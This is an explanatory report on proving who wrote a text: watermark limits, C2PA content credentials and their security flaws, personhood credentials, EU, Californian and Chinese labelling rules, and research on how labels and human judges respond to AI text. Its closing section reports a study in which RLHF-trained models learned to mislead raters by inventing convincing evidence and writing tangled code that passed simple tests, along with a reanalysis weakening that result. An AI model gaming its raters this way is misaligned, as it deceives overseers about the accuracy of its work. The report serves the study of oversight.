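A watermark that survives editing can end up on words the model never produced. Suppose a model writes 200 words of correct advice about a medicine, and someone inserts a "not" that makes the advice dangerous. The change spoils about five marks and lowers the z score only from 4.2 to 4.1, so the test would still link the dangerous version to the company behind the model.

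Puccetti describes this as a conflict between making marks hard to remove and making them hard to forge. Marks that survive heavy editing can be forged, because people can change what a text says and keep its mark, while marks that nobody can forge, such as a digitally signed record attached to a file, are easy to remove. Using both helps, but a forger could still remove the signed record, alter the text and leave the watermark in place. A company accused of producing harmful text may therefore have good grounds to dispute a positive result from its own watermark test.

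No future watermark design is likely to survive every kind of rewriting. Most requests have an enormous number of good answers, and a test with a 1% false positive rate can count only a small share of them as marked, or it would flag too many answers written by people. If someone turns a marked answer into another good answer whose wording is unrelated to the watermark's key, the new answer has only a 1% chance of testing positive. This follows from the false positive rate alone, so a more sophisticated pattern wouldn't change it.

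The argument applies only to thorough rewriting by someone who can maintain the text's quality. Marks can survive lighter changes, and for many people a thorough rewrite would be more trouble than writing the text themselves. But this gives less protection now that language models have made good rewriting very easy. Li expects textGrain to be useful mainly against people who pass on a model's text unchanged.

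Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, and says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable as far as the wording goes. But a peer reviewer could get all their criticisms of a paper from Claude and put them in their own words. The review would have no watermark, and the editor would still not get the independent opinion they asked for.

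## What can signatures and credentials prove about who wrote a text?

A digital signature can prove that someone with access to a particular secret key approved an exact file, but not that the content is true or that a person wrote it. For example, a signature can be equally valid on an essay written by a student and one written by a chatbot.

A signature, unlike a detector or a watermark, depends on a signer who wants others to know where a file came from, so it is most useful to people and institutions that want to prove a file's true origin.

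### How software checks a signed file

Suppose a research institute publishes a report as a PDF and wants readers to be able to confirm that it came from the institute and that nobody has altered it.

The institute's software first calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every byte of the file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash by trial and error would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts.

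The software then signs the hash with a private key, which the institute keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. In RSA, a widely used method, both keys are numbers. In an example with small numbers, the public key might be 3 and 33 and the private key 7. If the hash is 4, the software calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33, and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A reader's software calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone had changed the file so that its hash was 5, the remainder would not match. A forger could work out this private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can split in a useful time.

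A public key is only a number, so anybody could publish one under the institute's name. The institute therefore obtains a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority states that the key belongs to the institute and signs that statement. A second authority may have vouched for the first. The reader's software follows this chain of trust until it reaches an authority on its list of accepted authorities.

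The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for attaching signed records to files. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, defines assertions as statements about a file, such as which tool created it. Software bundles the assertions into a claim and signs it. The assertions, claim, and signature together form a manifest. A careful checker recalculates the file's hash, tests the signature, follows the chain of certificates behind it, and confirms that none of them has been revoked.

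If every check succeeds, the reader knows that this key signed these bytes and these statements. A thief could still have used the key, or the institute could have signed an AI-written report that nobody there had read. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that valid provenance doesn't prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has no obvious reason to understate what the standard can do.

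### Content credentials and copied text

Cameras were among the first products to add these signed records, called content credentials. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do so in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Google announced support for them in its Pixel 10 phones in September 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Big Tech's C2PA Content Credentials standard for fighting deepfakes*). AI companies have been slower to adopt them. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labels.

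Young and colleagues explain that, for text, the standard mainly suits PDFs and Office documents, because these have room for the record. Someone who copies three paragraphs from the institute's PDF into an email does not copy the record with them. Screenshots and most uploads also remove it from images. Honest people do these things every day, so a missing credential is not evidence of deception.

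C2PA has tried to solve this problem for plain text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte. Software can translate a manifest into these characters and add them to the text, where they can survive copying and pasting. A 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this breaks Unicode's own rules for the characters. Retyping the text also removes the record, so the method offers little protection against someone who wants to get rid of it. If a reader copies only one paragraph, a hash of the whole text won't match it.

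Even an intact credential can mislead. Nemecek and colleagues made 500 AI images, added an invisible watermark marking them as AI-generated, and signed them with a record that mentioned only a photo editor. The signatures were valid because C2PA doesn't require signers to declare that AI made an image. Software that compared the signed record with the watermark correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, but the researchers had prepared every image themselves with a single type of watermark. This comparison would be harder for text because few readers have access to the AI companies' watermark tests.

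Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found security problems in C2PA itself. C2PA makes it optional to check whether a certificate's owner has revoked it. A photographer showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid while another company's tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

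Researchers replaced the date on a signed image and changed the location on a Pixel 10 Pro photograph without the checking software detecting either change. A signed image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

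Young and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that version 2.3 of the standard introduced security levels for signing devices' certificates, so checking tools can tell well-protected cameras from weak ones. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that this version took up some of their suggestions. But their complaint about contradictory verdicts concerns the checking tools, and C2PA's certification programme sets no security requirements for those. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, fixed none of the remaining problems. An editor who receives a signed file can reasonably treat a valid result as support for the sender's account, but should also contact the sender before making an important decision.

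### Records of the writing process

A signature on a finished essay doesn't show how the essay was written, but some tools record the writing process. According to Grammarly, Grammarly Authorship tracks a document in Microsoft Word or Google Docs and lets a teacher replay the writing from start to finish.

Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a test of Grammarly's report on where a document's text came from. When the site's writer wrote an ordinary article, the report attributed 95% of the text to a human. It also identified an essay pasted from ChatGPT. But when Google's Gemini generated an essay inside the document, the report classed all of it as "unknown". The writer then reworded that essay with Grammarly's own "Humanize" feature, and the report's headline changed to 75% "Typed by a Human".

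Grammarly corrected the headline within a month, as the site confirmed in *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025). But text generated inside a document was still labeled as unknown.

Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, concludes that keystroke timing can confirm that a person operated the keyboard but not that the person originated the text. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) is one attempt to find richer evidence. Drafts that show an argument changing are more informative than typing speed, partly because a teacher can ask the student why they deleted a paragraph.

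Process records are most valuable to honest writers. A student whom a detector wrongly flagged can show two hours of false starts and corrections. Plagiarism Today recommends that students turn the tool on for this reason, and that teachers look at the replay and the time spent instead of the percentages. A 500-word essay written in less than two minutes needs an explanation, whatever the percentages are.

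### Proving that a person holds the account

Sometimes an overseer cares less about the text than about whether a real person sent it. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a digital credential for this purpose in *Personhood credentials* (2024). *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes the three parties involved. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them a credential, and the user presents it to a service, such as a survey website. The service learns that an issuer has vouched for the user, but not who the user is.

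The credential can also limit each person to one account. If the issuer gives each person only one credential, and it always produces the same code for the same service, the service can detect when someone tries to register again. If the code also differs between services, two services can't use the codes to combine their records on that person.

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, verifies people with a device called the Orb, which photographs their faces and irises. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that World's check for video calls became available to all of Zoom's business customers in October 2026. Its first partners included Bain Capital and Pantera Capital. Pantera and Bain's crypto arm had both bought World's digital currency, so their participation is weak evidence of wider demand. Singal (2026), in *World brings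 biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World has also launched tools for banks and for verifying AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user.

A personhood credential would have made it harder to send the Southern California air agency emails in the names of people who knew nothing about them, but it would not have shown whether the remaining senders wrote their own emails. A verified person can still paste text from a chatbot, as the Prolific participants who used ChatGPT did, or lend or sell the credential. The credential helps an official count people but not a researcher who needs each person's own words.

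### Identifiers and logs for AI systems

Credentials can also identify the AI system and the person responsible for it. Vidal and Monperrus propose an identifier for AI systems that write research papers, modelled on ORCID, which has issued more than 25 million identifiers to human researchers. Each record would include the model's name and version and link to the ORCID of a human operator. If an AI-written paper contained invented data, a journal would know whom to contact.

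The proposal depends on operators declaring their systems. A paper by an undeclared AI author looks like any other submission, and some AI identities have already obtained identifiers designed for people.

Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Inspectable AI for Science* that researchers who use AI openly keep a log of the model, its settings, the prompts, the outputs and the author's later edits. In their demonstration, a model organised human-written reading notes into a literature review. They replaced confidential parts of the log with hashes. If the journal later asks for the original text of those parts, an editor can calculate its hashes and compare them with the published ones.

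If a log's hash matches the one the authors published, the log hasn't changed since then. The authors could still have left out a second conversation in which a model supplied the main argument, so a log is better evidence that the recorded conversations happened than that no others did.

Signed records are a stricter check when an AI agent has to ask for something. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's protocol for payments by agents, in which the customer signs a mandate containing a hash of the transaction. If an agent changes the order, the hash no longer matches. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that an agent started outside such a system has no credential, so participating businesses can refuse to deal with it.

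These systems can still fail when one agent delegates work to another. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), attackers can also steal an agent's credentials or manipulate its instructions without changing the underlying model. The identifier would then still point to the right model, even though the attacker controlled what it did.

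A shop can require a signed mandate because every agent that wants to buy something has to go through its checkout. But a legislator who ignored every email that lacked a credential would be ignoring almost all emails from constituents.

### When unsigned work looks suspicious

If AI companies and users won't reliably mark AI output, honest authors can mark their own work instead. This was part of C2PA's original purpose. Young and colleagues recall that Microsoft's early research aimed to certify authentic news, and that disclosing AI content came later. Kodera (2026), writing for ITmedia, describes a return to that purpose now that AI can make video that viewers can't distinguish from real footage, and gives Ukraine's public broadcaster as an example.

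In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) compares the likely result to the web's move from HTTP to its encrypted version, HTTPS. Online platforms might highlight files with a verified origin or rank them higher.

Treating unsigned texts as suspect would harm honest people who don't sign. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 texts, 900 written by people and 100 by AI, and none of the AI texts is signed.

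| Human writers who sign | Unsigned human texts | Unsigned AI texts | AI share of unsigned texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

An editor who knows these figures would have good reason to doubt the last nine human writers, even though those writers have done nothing differently. They may use old software, work without an institution behind them, or be afraid to identify themselves. The figures also make signatures look more reliable than they would be in practice, since people can sign AI text too.

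WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, expects a large share of online content will never have a traceable origin. Young and colleagues call for research into how platforms can display credentials without discrediting authentic media that lacks them. A publisher can reduce this harm by accepting other evidence, such as a phone call or drafts, and never rejecting a text just because it is unsigned.

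### The privacy objection

A record of who made a file can endanger its maker. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (July 2026), reviewed by about thirty experts before publication, sets out seven scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one about a documentary filmmaker whose editing software adds her account details to every file by default. The option to turn this off is in an advanced menu that she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip to a press freedom group, intending to stay anonymous but unaware that the file contains her name.

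Governments could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry a credential, and C2PA's standard would already allow this. Readers are exposed too, because checking a file can leave a record of who looked at it.

WITNESS presents these as scenarios, so they show what the system makes possible but not how often such things happen. WITNESS still supports provenance with safeguards, as it explains in *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). C2PA's standard lets people remove some sensitive details and asks companies to make credentials optional, but World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that products can override these protections.

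Paquin, a Microsoft researcher who also worked on the company's study, compares several technical remedies. They differ in whether readers can tell that the same person signed two files, and in whether the authority that issued the certificate can trace the signer.

| Method | Can readers link two files? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does the standard allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate the signer makes | Yes | No issuer exists | Yes |
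| A new certificate for every file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signatures | No | No | Not yet |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Partly |

Google uses a new certificate for every file on the Pixel 10. This stops strangers from using certificates to link a photographer's files to each other, but a court could still order the issuer to identify the photographer.

Unlinkable signatures offer more protection. With selective disclosure, a news agency could issue a photographer with a credential containing a name, an employer and an expiry date, and the photographer's software could then prove only that the agency had signed a credential for one of its staff. With a zero-knowledge proof, the signer uses an ordinary certificate, then replaces that certificate with a mathematical proof that a valid one exists. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but current checking tools can't read the second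 kind. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) applies similar proofs to records of the writing process, so that writers don't have to hand over every keystroke.

Privacy and security don't always conflict. C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because an online check reveals to the certificate authority which certificate somebody is looking up. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that software could instead download a list of all revoked certificates, which would reveal much less, but the standard forbids such lists.

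The remedies can't prevent a government from requiring names. They also make oversight harder, because people can't question an untraceable signer about a false statement. For a witness to police violence, anonymity is probably worth that drawback. A company that publishes safety test results has a much weaker case for anonymity, and can sign in its own name without identifying the employee who wrote the text.

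### Someone to hold responsible

An overseer who can't tell who wrote a text can still require somebody to sign for it. Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft letters to patients' family doctors, and a hospital doctor signs each one. If a letter gives the wrong dose, the hospital knows which doctor to ask, regardless of who wrote it. Having to sign also gives the doctor a reason to read the letter first.

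A signature doesn't guarantee that the signer evaluated the text. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that an approval given without any real evaluation is still attributable to the person who gave it, as with any signed document, but that recording approvals doesn't prevent people from giving them this way. A doctor who signs 400 letters in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each. With a reliable log of signing times, the hospital could see this and give the doctor fewer letters instead of waiting for a mistake to blame on them.

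## What do labelling laws require, and do labels improve judgment?

EU law requires AI companies to put a machine-readable mark in most of the longer texts their systems write, but it rarely requires anyone to tell readers that AI wrote the text. Publishers must label AI text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

When readers see a label, it affects their opinion of the writer more than their ability to judge the text. People who know that AI wrote an apology think worse of the sender. In a study of news headlines, a label made readers doubt both true and false headlines.

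### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places separate duties on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. The suppliers, which the Act calls providers, develop a system or have it developed and offer it under their own name. Article 50(2) requires them to ensure, as far as technically feasible, that the system's output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or that leave the user's material substantially unchanged.

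Article 50(4) applies to deployers, meaning organisations and professionals that use an AI system. They must disclose deepfakes, which are AI images, audio or video that people could mistake for the real thing. They must also disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Someone who uses AI only for personal purposes isn't a deployer, so neither duty applies.

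If a newspaper uses ChatGPT to summarise a town council's decision, OpenAI must make the summary detectable as AI-generated. The newspaper must add a visible notice, unless an editor has reviewed the summary and the newspaper takes responsibility for it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a weather service's storm warning on social media as an example of public-interest text. They exclude a fantasy novel and a chatbot's news summary that only the person who requested it can see. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

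Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection duty, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission had originally proposed 2 February 2027, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. Deployers got no extra time. They don't have to label text they published before August, but they must label text they generated before then and published later.

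The law leaves the technical details to the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 June. Under the Code, a file such as a PDF normally needs both digitally signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the law. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The published list doesn't include DeepSeek or Moonshot, two Chinese developers of models that anyone can download.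 The law still applies to companies outside the EU that offer AI systems there.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer a free public detection tool. The law does not cover text, so if a company in California publishes an AI-written press release with an AI-generated photograph, it requires a disclosure only in the photograph.

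China's 2025 labelling measures cover text and do more than the EU's to put a label in front of readers. A chatbot that writes an article must include a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. The file's metadata must also contain a hidden mark, and platforms must check for it when someone uploads the file.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text? | Yes | No | Yes |
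| Who adds a hidden mark? | The provider | Large providers | The provider |
| Who adds a visible label? | The deployer, for deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | The user, if they choose the option that the provider must offer | The provider, and users must declare AI content when they post it |
| What must online platforms do? | Nothing under Article 50 if they only host the content | From 2027, large platforms must show provenance data they find | Check for marks and label AI content |
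| Start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

Text can still lose the labels that the Chinese rules require. Copying it removes the metadata, as with content credentials, and a user can delete the visible notice, although the measures prohibit this. Users can also ask the provider for a version without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. When a platform finds no mark but detects other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI. Platforms could mistakenly apply that label to the work of people who write in an unusual or formulaic style.

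California's law omits text. The omission has a technical justification, since marks in text are easier to lose than marks in images, but it means the law does not protect readers of AI-written text.

### Why a mark may never reach a reader

A watermark doesn't inform anyone until somebody tests for it. Article 50(5) requires people to receive the information no later than their first exposure to the content. For machine-readable marks, the European Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone who wants to check a text opens the detection tool. Under this interpretation, the provider has complied even if a reader never suspects AI and so never checks.

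A suspicious reader may not have access to the tool either. The Code requires signatories to offer free detection, and to open it to the general public if the public may see the content. But it lets them restrict tests for text watermarks to verified experts, because these tests can produce misleading results. That concern is fair, given how much harm a false accusation can do. Anthropic, for example, offers its test to regulators, journalists and researchers. The Code describes the restriction as temporary but sets no end date.

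This restriction is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which require providers to make detection available to anyone who may see the content. Companies that sign the Code can still rely on it in practice because the Commission has approved it.

Expert users still need to know which company's test to run. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that signatories must make their watermark tests work together by 2 February 2027. They could route each request to the right company's test, put a public signpost in the content that identifies the right tool, run a shared detector, or use another method that works equally well.

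Signatories must also let users download a digitally signed result containing the time of the test and a hash of the text. If a university accused a student based on a watermark test, the student could check that the hash matched the essay they had submitted. A match would prove that the university tested that essay, but not that the result was correct.

Short texts often have no mark. The guidelines exclude single words, captions and computer code from the marking duty, and the Code requires watermarks only in plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A 100-word product review or survey answer may therefore fall within Article 50(2) and still have no watermark, even if the company has followed the Code.

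Longer texts can also fall outside the duty to tell readers about AI writing. A student's essay, a cover letter, a peer review and an email to a legislator normally go to particular people, so they don't count as published. The guidelines exclude private correspondence, even when it is for professional purposes. Article 50(4) therefore doesn't entitle teachers, employers and editors to a visible label, although they are among the readers who most need to know who wrote a text.

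National authorities enforce most of these rules. The EU's AI Office supervises systems such as ChatGPT, where one company supplies both the model and the product, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

Anyone can complain to an authority, but readers are unlikely to complain about a missing label if they don't suspect that AI wrote the text. A positive watermark test wouldn't prove that a publisher had broken the law, because AI text that a person has reviewed can legally be published without a label. The authority would have to find out whether a real review took place.

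### Human review in place of a label

A publisher can use this exemption only if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The hospital doctor who signs AI-drafted letters has a similar role.

Under the European Commission's standard for the review, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system review the text isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies.

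For example, a listed company can publish an AI-written sustainability report without a label if its compliance staff have properly reviewed it. Someone who publishes an AI-written book on climate change without any competent review must label it.

The record-keeping requirements are much weaker. Signatories must identify who has editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures they use for reviews, but the Code explicitly doesn't require them to document the review of each text. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

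There is good reason not to make newspapers give regulators a file on every article, since a government could use the files to pressure journalists. But if an authority asks about an unlabelled article, the publisher may have no evidence that anyone read it. Even a brief internal log of who checked what, and for how long, would make it riskier for a publisher to falsely claim that someone had reviewed an article.

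A real review can still miss mistakes. Suppose a website publishes 1,000 AI articles, 100 of which contain a serious error. If its reviewers caught 44% of the errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, and corrected them all, 56 articles with errors would still appear without a label. If the reviewers did as well as Irons and colleagues' participants, about 26 would remain when they consulted the source articles, and about 59 when they had only AI-written explanations.

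Those experiments used different tasks, so their figures can't predict how well a newsroom would perform, but they suggest that the exemption protects readers much better when reviewers check the original sources. The law requires fact-checking but sets no minimum success rate, so a publisher could comply in good faith with a review that misses half the errors.

Even so, the exemption has an advantage over a label, because a reviewer can remove some mistakes before readers see the text, whereas with a label each reader has to look for them. Most readers of a medical article would be better off with a careful check by a doctor than with a notice that AI had written it.

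### What a label changes

A label can change how much people like a text, how much it persuades them, or how well they tell true claims from false ones. We can infer little about one of these effects from evidence about another.

The effect on liking can be large. Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* describes two experiments that Jiaqi Zhu and Molnar reported in 2026. More than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, such as an apology by email. The researchers told one group that a person had written the messages, another that AI had, and a third that either could have. They told the fourth group nothing about the source.

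Participants who believed that AI had written the messages described the sender as lazy or insincere, while those who believed that a person had written the same words called the sender genuine and thoughtful. Those who knew nothing about the source were just as positive as those who believed the writer was human. Even people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious, although they judged openly AI-written messages a little less harshly.

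Admitting to AI use can therefore put people at a disadvantage. Someone who discloses that an apology was AI-written will probably make a worse impression than someone who keeps quiet, whose recipient is unlikely to suspect anything. An unenforceable disclosure rule would mainly harm the people who obey it.

The harsher judgments may be reasonable when a text is partly evidence of effort, as an apology or a tailored cover letter is. They would make less sense for a storm warning, where the reader needs to know whether the storm is coming.

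Labels can also change ratings of quality. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, reports that readers often preferred the AI stories until they learned who had written them. The text hadn't changed, so the lower ratings don't show that readers had found a fault in the writing. Readers may still have good reasons to care about a story's author, such as wanting to hear about another person's experience.

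Labels seem to have less effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

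*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

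The two studies' results may differ because a headline gives readers little besides the label to judge by, whereas a policy message contains arguments. Gallegos and colleagues also described their AI as an expert, which may have reassured people.

A label can lower readers' trust without improving their judgment. Suppose readers believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and a label reduces both figures by five points. Readers now believe fewer headlines of both kinds, but the gap is still 30 points. The label would help only if most of the labelled headlines were false.

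Altay and Gilardi traced the distrust to readers' assumption that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision. Under the EU rules, readers will often be right about the lack of supervision, because public-interest text needs a label only if it hasn't been properly reviewed. In the example of the 1,000 articles, 10% of unreviewed articles would contain a serious error, compared with 5.6% of reviewed ones. Readers would have reason to be more careful with labelled articles, but would be wrong to dismiss them, since 90% would contain no serious error.

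But most readers won't know about the exemption. The EU's optional icons contain the words "AI generated" or "AI modified", and neither indicates whether anyone checked the text. Some publishers may also voluntarily label articles they have reviewed, which would make the label a weaker sign that nobody had checked an article. A notice such as "No person has checked this article" would be more useful to readers.

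### Arguments over mandatory marking

Marking can be justified even if it doesn't make every reader a better judge. The European Commission argues in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* that people should know when they encounter AI content so that they can make informed decisions and adjust how much they trust it. A reader may want to know that AI wrote a column even if every fact in it is correct. Hidden marks could also let researchers measure how much AI text appears on a website, or help a platform find a campaign that posts thousands of long messages, without readers having to notice anything.

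Companies have accepted the Code with reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presents Google's signature as support for responsible AI use. But Google warned about extra regulatory complexity, and Meta warned that a growing number of labels could overwhelm people, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Both companies have a financial interest in simpler rules, but Meta's concern is reasonable because readers may ignore a label that appears on almost everything, including text that AI only tidied up.

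*Transparency as Architecture* (2026) raises the more technical objection that companies can't comply just by adding a label at the end, and that tracking the origin of each part of a text isn't feasible when editors and AI repeatedly revise it. The Commission's later guidelines remove some of this difficulty, since providers don't have to record a text's full history, but they don't help a reader who wants to know which paragraphs came from AI.

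The case for watermarking long texts is stronger than for relying on labels to protect readers. A watermark doesn't burden readers and can help investigators, even if it survives only in lightly edited text. A visible label can make readers distrust accurate work, and publishers who expect that reaction have a reason to falsely claim that someone reviewed the text.

The Commission tested its icons with people in several member states, who noticed and understood the versions with words more easily. The tests also covered perceived authenticity and trust, but a reader can notice and understand an icon and still believe a false article. A more useful test would give people accurate and inaccurate articles, with and without the icon, and count the errors they found and the correct statements they rejected.

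## Do human judges reward accuracy or persuasiveness?

People reward accuracy when they already know something about the subject or can reliably check the answer. Otherwise, an AI system can often persuade them of a false answer about as easily as a true one. So an overseer who stops asking who wrote a text and judges only whether it is right can still make serious mistakes.

Researchers need to measure accuracy and persuasiveness separately. A model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. Its persuasiveness is how often people accept its answers, or how far their opinions move towards those answers, whether or not the answers are correct. To measure both, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judges don't.

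### How training can raise approval without accuracy

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and a model can win more approval without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right. Raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 600 in total. If the model got another 100 questions right, raters would approve 640. If it still got only 500 right but made its wrong answers convincing enough for raters to approve 60% of them, they would approve 700. Training that counts only approvals would favour the second change.

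*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect in two small language models. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers compared verdicts on each model's work before and after RLHF. For the reading questions, they tried one reward model built for the task and one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers.

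| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The judges worked at least as hard after RLHF, since the readers still used their full three minutes and the students wrote slightly more tests. But the reading model now invented more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

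Later work has weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passages. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't have identified a correct answer.

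Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. They reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the tests with people. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, although the 2024 paper doesn't mention it.

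The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers, but better evidence of what can happen when training provides no way to distinguish correct answers from plausible but wrong ones. A developer could create the same conditions, even with correct code, by asking people to rate answers far beyond their knowledge.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

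To study whether judges reward accuracy or persuasiveness, researchers often use a set-up called consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues to a judge for one answer, right or wrong. In the usual version, they make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use chatbots. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 75%.

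A high score is therefore possible even with no oversight at all. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people discuss difficult questions with a language model, and these pairs did better than either the people or the model alone. People seemed able to get good answers from an unreliable model by questioning it.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the conversations and gives a simpler explanation for the results on one of the two tasks, a test of factual knowledge. People who answered correctly exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who answered incorrectly (an average of 4.5 turns against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

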